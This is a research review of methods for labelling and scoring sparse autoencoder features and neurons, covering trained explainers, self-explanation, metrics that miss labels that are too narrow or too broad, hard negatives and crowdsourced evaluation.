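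Relying on the score to reveal the problem also assumes that somebody calculates the score and that readers look at it. Scoring takes far more compute than labelling, so people who label a large collection have a reason to skip it. If the explainer abstained, readers would see that wherever the label would otherwise appear, even if nobody had calculated a score.

### Explainers trained on clean features

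Some newer explainers don't read examples at all. Meng and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 3 to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction, which is the vector that the SAE adds to its reconstruction when the feature is active. They add this direction to the explainer's own internal activations while it reads a fixed prompt:

*h*′ = *h* + α *n̄* *v̂*

Here *h* is the explainer's activation vector at a token of the prompt, *v̂* is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, *n̄* is the average length of the vectors being changed, and α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt ends with "The target concept is:", and the explainer completes the sentence in at most 15 tokens.

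The explainer learned from Neuronpedia labels that had passed a strict filter. Another language model graded each feature, and a feature entered the training set only if it scored at least 4 out of 5 for both the consistency of its examples and the specificity of its label, and the label fitted at least 87.5% of the examples. The grader was told to reject features that mix unrelated meanings and to give low marks to vague labels such as "important words". Filtering made sense because so few of the 200 sampled features had an accurate label, but it left the explainer with almost no mixed features to train on. The filter would also have rejected a label such as "no single pattern".

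Meng and colleagues measured the explainer's performance only on features that had passed the filter. Their best version agreed with Neuronpedia's label for 52–81% of features, depending on the test set. It also gave a phrase for the rest, without marking those answers as less reliable. They did not measure what it does with a mixed feature.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Meng and colleagues injected two features at once. A feature for love and enthusiasm, combined with one for coffee, produced "love of coffee". River names and overflowing produced "river overflow". Deadlines and fatigue produced "deadlines and exhaustion", which keeps the two concepts separate. Meng and colleagues present these results as a success because the phrases preserve both meanings. As labels for mixed features, though, the first two would be wrong. A feature that activates on coffee or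 on enthusiasm has two triggers, and "love of coffee" describes only their overlap.

This experiment imitates one kind of mixed feature fairly well. In the theory of Mencattini and colleagues, a merged feature points along the sum of its concepts' directions, and Meng and colleagues injected such a sum. But Meng and colleagues chose which examples to publish, and the concepts in each pair go together naturally. It remains unclear how the explainer would describe a pair of unrelated concepts, such as Socrates and Los Angeles.

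Training an explainer on the highest-scoring of several candidate labels could also teach it to label every feature, because even a feature with no pattern has a highest-scoring candidate.

### When a model explains its own features

A model can also explain its own features without extra training. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2B for the meaning of the word "X" and replaced the model's internal activation at "X" with a feature's decoder direction. The model then completed the answer as if the feature were a word.

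The results depended heavily on how strongly the feature was inserted. When the insertion was too weak, the model gave a range of contradictory explanations, and when it was too strong, the model gave generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". In both cases each answer looks like an ordinary definition, so a reader who sees only one may not notice the failure.

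Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for signs that would identify a good strength automatically. One was self-similarity, which measures how closely the model's activation at the end of the prompt, in a later layer, points in the direction of the feature. It kept rising even after the answers had become generic. The other was the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer, which is high when the model is unsure how to begin. Entropy tended to rise at strengths where the answers became generic, so they combined the two:

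composite = α · self-similarity − (1 − α) · entropy

In this formula, α is a weight between 0 and 1, and both measures are put on a common scale before they are combined. The composite measure ranked the best strength in the top three much more often than either measure did alone.

Self-similarity also provided a rough rule for abstaining, which was to treat an explanation as a failure if self-similarity stayed low at every strength. The rule wrongly rejected a feature whose explanations captured part of its meaning, and wrongly accepted a "Sara"/"trace" feature that the model failed to explain. The right threshold also varied between layers. Failures were easier to spot with a different prompt, which asked the model to repeat "X" four times, because the model usually produced a blank or the word "repeat" when that prompt failed.

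Training seems to make the method less sensitive to strength. The explainer built by Meng and colleagues performed about equally well at strengths (α) from 0.1 to 1. At 0.01, its agreement with Neuronpedia's labels fell from 52% to 19% on one test set, and most of its answers were unrelated to the reference. The test counted a broader label as agreeing with a narrower one, so some answers between 0.1 and 1 could have become vague without lowering the measured agreement.

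### Ways to abstain

The simplest change would be to let the explainer answer "polysemantic" or "no clear pattern". Researchers could test this by giving it random passages, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with people, and passages pooled from two unrelated features. The explainer abstains too little if it still writes confident labels for random passages, and too much if it declines to label features that already have well-tested labels. "Polysemantic" and "no clear pattern" should be separate answers because a feature with two clear triggers can have an accurate label containing "or". An explainer that detects a mixture may still give one label. One labelling agent flagged a feature as possibly polysemantic but kept rephrasing its single label.

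A separate grader could decide whether to abstain, instead of the explainer. Meng and colleagues' filter already grades how consistent a feature's examples are, without regard to the label, and a low grade could lead to an abstention. They checked 50 of the features that passed and found the examples generally coherent, but they report no such check on the features that failed. The grader also gets at most 12 of the strongest examples, so it can't detect a trigger that is missing from them.

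Another proposal is to score the examples before anyone writes a label. It came from a small 2026 experiment on 40 features from Gemma 3 27B, in which three labelling methods all scored close to chance on detection and fuzzing. The explainer labelled each feature using its top five examples, or descriptions of the model's activations on them, and the test used the next ten. For one feature, the top three examples were about selling goods on the website Redbubble, the seventh was a software release note, and the eighth was an article about an Indian bandit. Mixed features, narrow examples or faults in the scoring could explain the near-chance scores, and the experiment was not designed to distinguish between these causes.

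For each peak activation, the proposal uses a small model to turn the text up to the peak and the text after it into separate vectors. It then averages the similarity over all pairs of examples, separately for the two parts. If either average is high, a cheap model can write the label. If both are low but the whole passages are similar, the feature goes to a more capable model. The proposal marks the remaining features "obscure" and leaves them for a person to examine.

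Nobody had tested this procedure when it was proposed, and an average over pairs can miss a rare second trigger. If five of ten examples come from each of two triggers, only 20 of the 45 pairs share a trigger, and the average should be low. If nine come from one trigger and one from the other, 36 of the 45 pairs share a trigger, and the feature could easily be mistaken for one with a single concept. Grouping the examples before labelling them could reveal the odd one, but only if the sample includes it.

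## Which scores notice a label that is too narrow or too broad?

Many of the scores in use drop when a label is too narrow or when it is too broad, but not in both cases, so they miss some of an explainer's mistakes. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) brought 18 ways of scoring a label into one framework, NeuronEval, and tested each for both errors.

### A neuron for pets

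They start with an imaginary neuron that activates only on pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three. Four possible labels do as follows:

| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the correct label, but "animal" has the same perfect recall, because recall takes no account of the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. "Dog" and "cat" have the same perfect precision as "pet", because precision takes no account of the active pictures that a label misses. Only the overlap, which is the intersection over union that Mu and Andreas used, puts "pet" alone at the top. Another measure that does so is the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

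F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 also equals 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two measures always rank labels in the same order.

A label that names only one trigger of a polysemantic feature is too narrow, like "dog", and a label that leaves out a condition of a compositional feature is too broad, like "animal". The overlap is low in both cases, at 0.25 for the label "Socrates" on the Socrates and Los Angeles feature and 0.1 for "the word 'stop'" on EleutherAI's "stop" feature. Another common failure is a label that names a theme shared by all of a neuron's strongest examples, when many other inputs with that theme don't activate the neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues count this as too broad.

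### Deleting and doubling

To test a scoring formula, Oikarinen and colleagues take a neuron, a label that suits it, and a list of the inputs that fit the label. In the missing-labels test, they delete a random half of the list to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they double the list by adding random inputs to imitate a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A formula passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

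They ran the tests in eight settings, with neurons and similar units from image models and from GPT-2. The lists came from the datasets themselves, so no scorer's errors could affect the results. These are the percentages of real units for which the score fell, averaged over the settings:

| Measure | What it is | After deleting half | After doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | agreement between label and activation over all inputs | 99% | 100% |
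| Cosine similarity | the same, without subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% |
| AUPRC | area under the curve of precision against recall | 96% | 99% |
| F1 | see above | 94% | 100% |
| IoU | see above | 94% | 100% |
| Recall | share of activations that the label covers | 99% | **0%** |
| Balanced accuracy | average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs | 99% | **54%** |
| AUC | chance that an active input fits the label better than an inactive one | 95% | **59%** |
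| Correlation, top-and-random | Pearson correlation on a special sample | **88%** | **60%** |
| Precision | share of fitting inputs that activate the unit | **46%** | 100% |
| Mean activation difference | average activation on fitting inputs minus the average on others | **60%** | 99% |
| Inverse AUC | chance that the unit is more active on a fitting input than on another | **53%** | 100% |
| Accuracy | share of all inputs that the label gets right | **24%** | **70%** |
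| Rank correlation | correlation between the two orderings of the inputs | **64%** | **49%** |

Only the first five measures passed both tests. Of the four measures missing from the table, a variant of balanced accuracy penalized narrow labels too little, and rank correlation on top-and-random samples did badly on both tests. The other two gave mixed results. The 46% for precision is roughly what chance would produce. Deleting inputs at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it falls about as often as it rises.

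The results imply that all four common scores for language-model feature labels are too lenient on broad labels. Detection and fuzzing scores use balanced accuracy, the embedding score is an AUC, and the simulation score of Bills and colleagues is a correlation on a top-and-random sample.

Random deletions and additions only crudely imitate real labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an image classifier with real subcategories and supercategories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. The same five measures passed, and some of those that failed did better than before. For example, balanced accuracy never fell enough to count as detecting the problem when the additions were random, but it did for 65% of neurons when the broad label was a real supercategory. This is probably because many supercategories are much more than twice as large as the category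 below them, and a very broad label is easier to detect than a slightly broad one.

### Why rare features cause the trouble

Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that the active inputs are rare. Take an ideal feature that activates on a share γ of all inputs and has a perfect label. Doubling the label's list has these effects on the scores:

| Measure | Fall in the score | If γ = 10% | If γ = 0.01% |
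|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Balanced accuracy | γ / 2(1 − γ) | 0.056 | 0.00005 |
| Accuracy | γ | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

There are as many extra inputs as active ones, so they halve the label's precision however rare the feature is. But they are a tiny share of the inactive inputs, which outnumber the active ones by 9,999 to 1 in the last column. Balanced accuracy averages the label's errors over all those inactive inputs, so the errors barely lower the score. Measures such as inverse AUC have a similar problem with narrow labels. The inputs that a narrow label misses are a tiny share of all the inputs that don't fit it, so they hardly change the average activation of that group.

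The threshold of 0.001 is arbitrary, and more measures would pass with a lower one. Oikarinen and colleagues reply that the choice makes no difference in principle, because at any threshold some features are rare enough that accuracy or balanced accuracy falls by less than the threshold, whereas F1 always falls by a third. This matters most for SAE features, which are usually rare.

A worked example shows how misleading a good score can be. Suppose that a feature activates in one of every 10,000 passages, and that its label fits all of those passages and 1% of the others. In a million passages, the feature activates in 100. The label fits those 100 and also 9,999 more, so when the label applies, it is right about 1% of the time. The table compares this with a balanced test of 100 active and 100 inactive passages, in which the label wrongly fits one passage:

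| Measure | Balanced test | Whole million |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Accuracy | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.995 | 0.02 |
| IoU | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.10 |

Even a measure that passes the tests has to be calculated on a sample that represents the whole collection, or corrected for how the sample was drawn. F1, IoU and correlation all reveal the problem in the full collection, but on the balanced sample their scores look as good as those from the measures that fail.

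Researchers can correct the estimate by weighting each passage in the balanced test by the number of passages it represents in the collection, which is 9,999 for an inactive passage and one for an active passage. The single error then counts 9,999 times, and the estimated precision is 100 / (100 + 9,999), or about 1%, which is the correct value. But this estimate depends on a single inactive passage. In 37% of such tests, none of the 100 inactive passages would fit the label, and the estimated precision would be 100%. Researchers can get a better estimate by deliberately testing passages that fit the label, including hard negatives, which resemble the active passages but don't activate the feature.

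Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many test inputs different measures need. With 95% confidence, the error in an estimated accuracy is at most

√(ln 40 / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of test inputs. For 10,000 inputs this is 0.014. For precision the formula is the same, but *n* counts only the inputs that fit the label, and for recall it counts only those that activate the feature. To estimate either to within 0.05 takes 738 inputs of the right kind. In the worked example, random sampling would supply that many label-fitting passages after about 73,000 draws, but it would take over seven million to supply as many activating ones. For inverse AUC, the guarantee is very weak when concepts are rare. If one input in 1,000 fits the label, 10,000 inputs guarantee an error of no more than 0.43,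 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. These are worst-case limits, and actual errors are usually smaller. In Yan and colleagues' simulations, accuracy settled down fastest of the five measures they compared, yet it is one of the measures that fail both of the tests above. A score can be very stable and still say little about the label.

### Top-and-random samples

Researchers often use top-and-random sampling, which makes the sampling problem worse. About half of the test inputs are those that activate the feature most strongly, and the rest are drawn at random from the whole collection. This method needs fewer test inputs than uniform sampling, because a uniform sample of a few dozen passages would usually contain no activations.

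For a rare feature, the random half seldom includes inputs that a slightly broad label would get wrong, so the score depends mostly on the top half, where a broad label does well. Oikarinen and colleagues tested samples of 25 top inputs and 25 random ones on their idealized neurons. When the concept was present in 10% of inputs, doubling the label's list lowered the correlation in 93% of trials. At 1%, it did so in 23% of trials, and at 0.1%, in 3%. With uniform sampling, the correlation fell in every trial.

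They also checked the measures on neurons whose correct labels are known. Each neuron in the last layer of an image classifier stands for one category, because training made it do so. Oikarinen and colleagues scored every pairing of a neuron with a label, and measured how reliably the correct pairs came out above the incorrect ones, with 1 meaning always. When the labels were the classifier's 1,000 categories, even recall reached 0.999. They then added 400 broader categories, with a neuron for each:

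| Measure | 1,000 categories | With broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 and IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.08 |

Recall and top-and-random correlation had looked excellent only because the available labels included no overly broad ones, which an explainer that writes freely can always produce. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that neurons in the last layer may differ from those elsewhere in a network, so the exact figures may not apply to other layers. A measure can also pass all these tests and still be flawed. Cosine similarity passed, but its result on this kind of test fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the researchers added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons, a change that does not affect what the neurons respond to.

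*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), from OpenAI, argues that the company's own 2023 simulation score depends too much on recall. It reports that a label covering every "stop" scored highly for the "don't stop" feature. The paper instead describes features with short word patterns that can include wildcards. A program can match these patterns against any amount of text, so calculating precision takes little compute, but the patterns can express far less than an English label.

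Researchers still test labels on top and random examples. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), which studies a variant of the SAE, uses GPT-4o to judge each label on 10 of the feature's top activations and 15 random ones.

### Checking the labels of 2023

The first thorough test of OpenAI's labels came within months of their release. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They counted about 1,700 such neurons, so the sample came from the highest-scoring 0.6% of all labels.

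Huang and colleagues measured precision and recall on separate sets of sentences. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the label and wrote a sentence around each, and the researchers checked whether the neuron activated on them. For recall, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether these fit the label. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the rest.

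The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. Labels assigned to neurons at random had an F1 of zero, so the real ones were informative. But even for these top-scoring labels, the neuron did not activate on about a third of the inputs that fit the label, and half of the inputs that activated it didn't fit. The correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, so a higher simulation score did not mean a better label.

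Two features of the study make the labels look somewhat worse. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation is usually weaker over such a narrow range. Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero, while Bills and colleagues claimed only that a label scoring above 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. A label could be right about the strong activations and miss many weak ones. The low precision is harder to explain this way, because a neuron that stays at or below zero on an input that fits its label isn't activating even weakly.

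Huang and colleagues explain with an example how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". If the two years are tested equally often, the label's precision is 0.5. The simulation score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. If a share *p* of the excerpts in the collection contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the random five does is

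1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ ≈ 5*p*

If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the test has a 0.5% chance of containing any evidence of the error. Two years later, the extra-labels test showed that the same weakness affects top-and-random samples in general.

Some of the labels that Huang and colleagues examined were both too broad and too narrow. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week". The neuron activated on many weekdays, but those that failed to activate it had no "on" before them. It also activated consistently on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". A correct label would need an AND to require the preposition and an OR to include the websites. Another neuron, labelled as responding to small or minor changes, activated about equally on big or major ones.

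The researchers manually inspected 100 labels that had recall errors, and opposites of this kind explained the errors for at least 6 of them. Most of the errors involved inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed coherent concepts of their own, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons. Precision was 0.78 for labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, and 0.62 for the rest.

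To measure precision, somebody has to decide which inputs fit the label, and the wording often makes this unclear. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not predict that a neuron will activate on a question mark. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues left out sentences when it was unclear whether they fit the label, so their results may make the vaguer labels look better than they are.

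### Do the labelled neurons do anything?

Huang and colleagues also swapped activations to test whether the network uses the neurons as their labels suggest. For example, GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on the same sentence with "2000" in place of "2023", record the activation of a neuron labelled "years", and insert that value while the model processes the original sentence. If the model uses that neuron to represent the year, its answer should change to 2001.

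They built tasks of this kind for several common concepts, including converting units for numbers, changing tense for verbs and naming capitals for places. The concepts in the main experiments covered 27% of the labels. For each task, the researchers swapped single neurons and also growing shares of a layer, starting with the neurons that had the best-scoring labels for the concept. For comparison, they also tried choosing neurons at random and choosing those whose actual activations best matched the concept in the test sentences.

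Neurons chosen by their labels changed the answers about as often as random ones. Those chosen by labels about numbers did somewhat better than random, but much worse than neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons ranked by their activations accounted for 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer. The researchers found no task in which a single neuron changed the model's answer.

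The absence of any effect from single neurons is only weak evidence against the labels. A network can spread a concept over hundreds of neurons, and a label can correctly describe what activates one of them even if editing that neuron alone has no effect. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence. Some neurons did carry the concepts, and they could be found from their activations but not from their labels. Using the labels to decide which neurons to edit would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

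### What later work changed

Research has shifted from neurons to SAE features, and some newer evaluations use several scores with opposite weaknesses. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) proposes four. For *clarity*, a language model writes texts that fit the label, and the score measures how reliably these activate the feature more strongly than random texts do. For *responsiveness* and *purity*, a language model judges whether real texts with strong and weak activations fit the label. Responsiveness measures how well the activations separate the texts that fit from those that don't, and purity falls when texts that don't fit are among those that activate the feature most strongly. *Faithfulness* measures whether changing the feature makes the network write about the concept.

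One example is a feature that activates on the expression "under someone's belt" but is labeled "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, because the texts that activated the feature did mention belts. Clarity was low, because new sentences about belts didn't activate it. Another feature's label correctly named its main concept, but purity was low because other things also activated the feature strongly. Low purity suggests that a feature responds to several concepts but doesn't prove it.

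*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) sorts the scores the same way. Clarity penalizes labels that are too broad and tolerates slightly narrow ones, while detection, fuzzing, responsiveness and purity penalize narrow labels and tolerate slightly broad ones. NeuronEval explains why clarity misses narrow labels. A test with generated texts counts only those texts as fitting the label, but some of the random texts may fit it too, and these are not marked as fitting. The test therefore needs a formula that is insensitive to such missing marks, and a formula like that can't detect a narrow label either. Huang and colleagues had avoided this problem by using generated sentences only for precision and real text for recall.

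Selecting labels by their simulation scores still didn't help much in 2025. Puri and colleagues examined 1,000 neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, labelled by an explainer that other researchers had trained on labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. This agrees with the −0.1 from 2023, though the model was newer and the measures were different.

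The separate scores also help show what is wrong with labels for SAEs. Neuronpedia's labels for an SAE with about 16,000 features averaged 0.43 for clarity and 0.67 for responsiveness. For an SAE with about 65,000 features, average clarity was lower, at 0.29, but responsiveness was almost the same, at 0.64. Labels that are too broad would produce this pattern, and Puri and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE divides concepts too finely for the explainer to put into words.

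The causal results for neurons have hardly improved. Average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE features of the same model. A score of 1 would mean that some change to the feature made every continuation mention the concept. These numbers can't be compared directly with those of Huang and colleagues, who used a different method. Compared with neurons, though, SAE features do seem to have more of the effects their labels suggest.

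### Asking people about all the inputs

Researchers often have people judge labels, usually by showing them a neuron's top inputs and asking how well the label fits. This measures only recall. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used people's judgements to calculate a correlation over all inputs. They believe theirs is the first crowdsourced study to use a measure that passes both tests.

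Asking three people about every picture in the test collection would have cost around $600 per label. A small uniform sample wouldn't work, because it would often contain no picture that fits the label. The researchers therefore used importance sampling. A cheap image model, SigLIP, first guesses which pictures fit the label. People then see mostly pictures where both the neuron's activation and SigLIP's guess suggest a large contribution to the correlation. To undo the bias, the calculation multiplies each picture's contribution by

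(its chance in a uniform sample) / (its chance in this sample)

so that the pictures chosen too often count for less. Top-and-random scores usually omit this step. It made the study about 30 times cheaper than uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

The other difficulty was that participants misjudged about 13% of pictures. If a concept appears in one picture in 1,000, that error rate produces about 150 false sightings for every true one. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the answers with a prior estimate of how likely each picture was to fit the label, so that a single mistaken "yes" had little effect. This reduced the number of answers needed by another factor of five. The final study used 90 pictures per label and two people per picture. It cost $720 for 1,000 labels, compared with an estimated $108,000 without the two improvements.

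The study compared single-concept labels from five methods, for 100 neurons in each of two image networks. The average correlations were all low:

| Method | How it finds a label | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | picks the concept that best predicts all activations | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | matches activations to concepts with an image-and-text model | 0.16 |
| MAIA | a language-model agent runs experiments on the neuron | 0.12 |
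| INVERT | picks the category that best separates activations | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | a language model describes the top pictures | 0.12 |

The two methods that use language models to write labels did no better than simpler methods that choose labels from a list. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is partly because the written labels are based only on the strongest activations and are too specific to cover the weaker ones. A test that used only the pictures with the strongest activations would not have lowered those labels' scores for missing the weaker ones. The language-model methods were also less consistent, producing very accurate labels for some neurons and poor ones for others.

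The comparison somewhat favours Linear Explanations, because Oikarinen and Weng developed the method and it chooses labels using SigLIP, which also helped to select the pictures and correct the answers. Linear Explanations still came first for both networks when the researchers left SigLIP out of the correction, though its lead over the second-best method was small (0.18 to 0.16 and 0.15 to 0.12). All the neurons came from late layers of image classifiers. Oikarinen and colleagues did not test SAE features, but they expect language-model methods to do better on them, because an SAE feature's top examples may better represent its other activations.

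## Why do vague labels score well?

A vague label can pass the usual tests because they contain hardly any passages that fit the label without activating the feature. Suppose that a label fits every passage that activates the feature, and that it also fits a share *q* of the inactive passages in the test. If the scorer makes no mistakes, the detection score is

½(1 + (1 − *q*)) = 1 − *q*/2

In random text, *q* is how often the label's subject comes up. Most subjects come up rarely, so *q* is small and the score stays close to 1. Hard negatives, which resemble the activating passages, can raise *q* close to 1 and lower the score to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

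### Random negatives and hard ones

The "stop" feature described by EleutherAI activates on "stop" after "don't" (60% of its activations in the earlier example) or "won't" (40%). If "stop" appears in one inactive passage in 200, three possible labels get these detection scores on average:

| Label | Random negatives | Half the negatives contain "stop" | All the negatives contain "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
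| the word "stop" | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| "stop" after "don't" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| "stop" after "don't" or "won't" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With random negatives, the vague label scores far higher than the precise but incomplete one, and almost as high as the correct one. When all the negatives contain "stop", the vague label scores lowest of the three.

The vague label will usually get a perfect score in a small test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies how the details of a labelling procedure affect its scores, tests each feature on ten random sentences that don't activate it. There is a 95% chance that none of the ten contains "stop". *DECODE* (2026) also picks its non-activating examples at random, so the practice is still common.

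A vague label scores poorly against random negatives if its subject is common. Nearly any 32-token passage contains a plural noun, so "plural nouns" would score little better than guessing for a feature that activates only on plural nouns in algebra. Vague labels with rare subjects still score well, such as "chess" for a feature that activates only on chess endgames.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) proposes using negatives that are similar to the activating sentences but don't activate the feature. For the "stop" feature, a good choice would be "The bus will stop here". The paper reports that tests with these negatives expose biases in existing labelling methods. It also reports that labels improved when the explainer wrote them in a structured format made up of components, and when it refined them repeatedly in a tree-shaped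 search. A label with several components has room for a second trigger or an extra condition.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how far scores fall. They trained an SAE on each of eight language models and picked 100 random features from each SAE. Qwen2.5-32B wrote a one-sentence label for each feature from up to 30 examples, and Mistral Small 24B used the label to judge new passages. Up to 50 of these activated the feature. The inactive passages were either random or hard, and a hard one was a passage that activated another feature with a similar decoder direction. The scores are AUCs, the chance that the scorer ranks an active passage above an inactive one:

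| Model | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.83 | 0.68 |

The average fell from 0.79 to 0.68, so the labels lost about two-fifths of their advantage over guessing. When the two language models swapped roles, it fell from 0.76 to 0.68. The choice of negatives also affects comparisons between models. With random negatives, the labels for Gemma-2-9B look clearly better than those for GPT-2, but with hard negatives there is no difference.

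The fall probably has other causes besides vague labels. A scorer makes more mistakes on close cases even when the label is right, and two features with similar directions may respond to much the same thing, leaving little for any label to distinguish. The result also depends on how hard the negatives are. These SAEs were small, with four features for each number in the layer's activations, and a larger SAE would have closer neighbours. Scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both chose their negatives the same way.

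### Scores that don't require a good label

In some tests, the right answers can be predicted without any label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2 Small. Each activating example is 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token is in the middle 91% of the time. The program that added wrong marks to the other examples almost never marked the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, and ignores the label and the words, scored 0.979, while the language models that read the labels averaged 0.838.

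Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the wrong marks had fallen on random tokens, the rule would have scored 0.880, which isn't clearly better than the language models. The language models don't seem to have relied on this shortcut, since they rarely followed it on the items where it led to the wrong answer, although there were only 16 such items for each scorer. But they tended to be more accurate on features where counting the marks was enough, so they may have picked up on the count. The shortcut is a weakness in the test, but there is little sign that it has raised the scores of vague labels.

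Vague labels could benefit more directly from a weakness in simulation: predictions can score well by distinguishing between excerpts, even if they don't distinguish between the tokens within them. The files for OpenAI's 2023 test list a neuron's top excerpts before the random ones. Chen tried a rule that predicts the same activation for every token in the first five excerpts and none in the rest. Over 400 neurons, its correlation with the real activations was 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions, which used the labels. A label like "cooking" could also distinguish between excerpts for a neuron that activates only on the word "simmer", if it let the simulator recognize the top excerpts. Chen chose this rule after looking at the data, so the size of its lead may be exaggerated.

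Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score that a rule can get on the same items without the label.

### Writing text to fit a label

Instead of searching for hard negatives, researchers can have a language model write passages that fit a label and check whether they activate the feature, as the clarity score does. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of Neuronpedia labels that failed this test. One label was about instructions for web development, and passages written from it didn't activate the feature. A narrower label for the same feature named the programming language Dart and objects such as "package:flutter", and passages written from it activated the feature strongly. Another feature's label was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. The label fits that word, but it also fits thousands of others that don't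 activate the feature. The paper uses both examples to show the strengths of its own explainer, so they don't indicate how common such labels are.

When passages that fit a label fail to activate the feature, the label may be too broad, or the feature may be unreliable and miss some passages of the very kind it usually responds to. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separate these two possibilities by leaving out the label. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its activating examples, and measure it in four steps:

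1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature, ten of them with the strongest activations and five from a sample that favours strong ones. Each passage includes ten tokens on either side of the activating token.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1 mini, without any label, and ask for ten new passages of the same kind. If the examples all mention watermelons, the new passages should too.
3. Run the new passages through the network.
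4. Calculate the share that activate the feature.

Tian and colleagues also tried giving the model an automated label with the examples. In these preliminary experiments, the new passages became less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, they believe the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. If so, a vague label can be worse than no label for a model that already has the examples.

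The main results come from an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features were sensitive, but of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated interpretability test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Tian and colleagues describe the 82 as "many", though they are only 6% of the high-scoring features. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was 0.24.

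Low sensitivity could also mean that GPT-4.1 mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, annotators compared single passages with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the 62 generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of 24 real activating passages. They rated only one of the 62 as unrelated. The generated passages were therefore nearly always the right kind of text, but the features did not activate on them.

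Even the best short label is too broad for an insensitive feature. "Watermelons" may describe everything that activates the feature, but many other mentions of watermelons don't activate it, and there is no visible difference between the two groups. A detection test with random negatives misses this because random text seldom mentions watermelons. Hard negatives would lower the score, but rewriting the label wouldn't raise it again.

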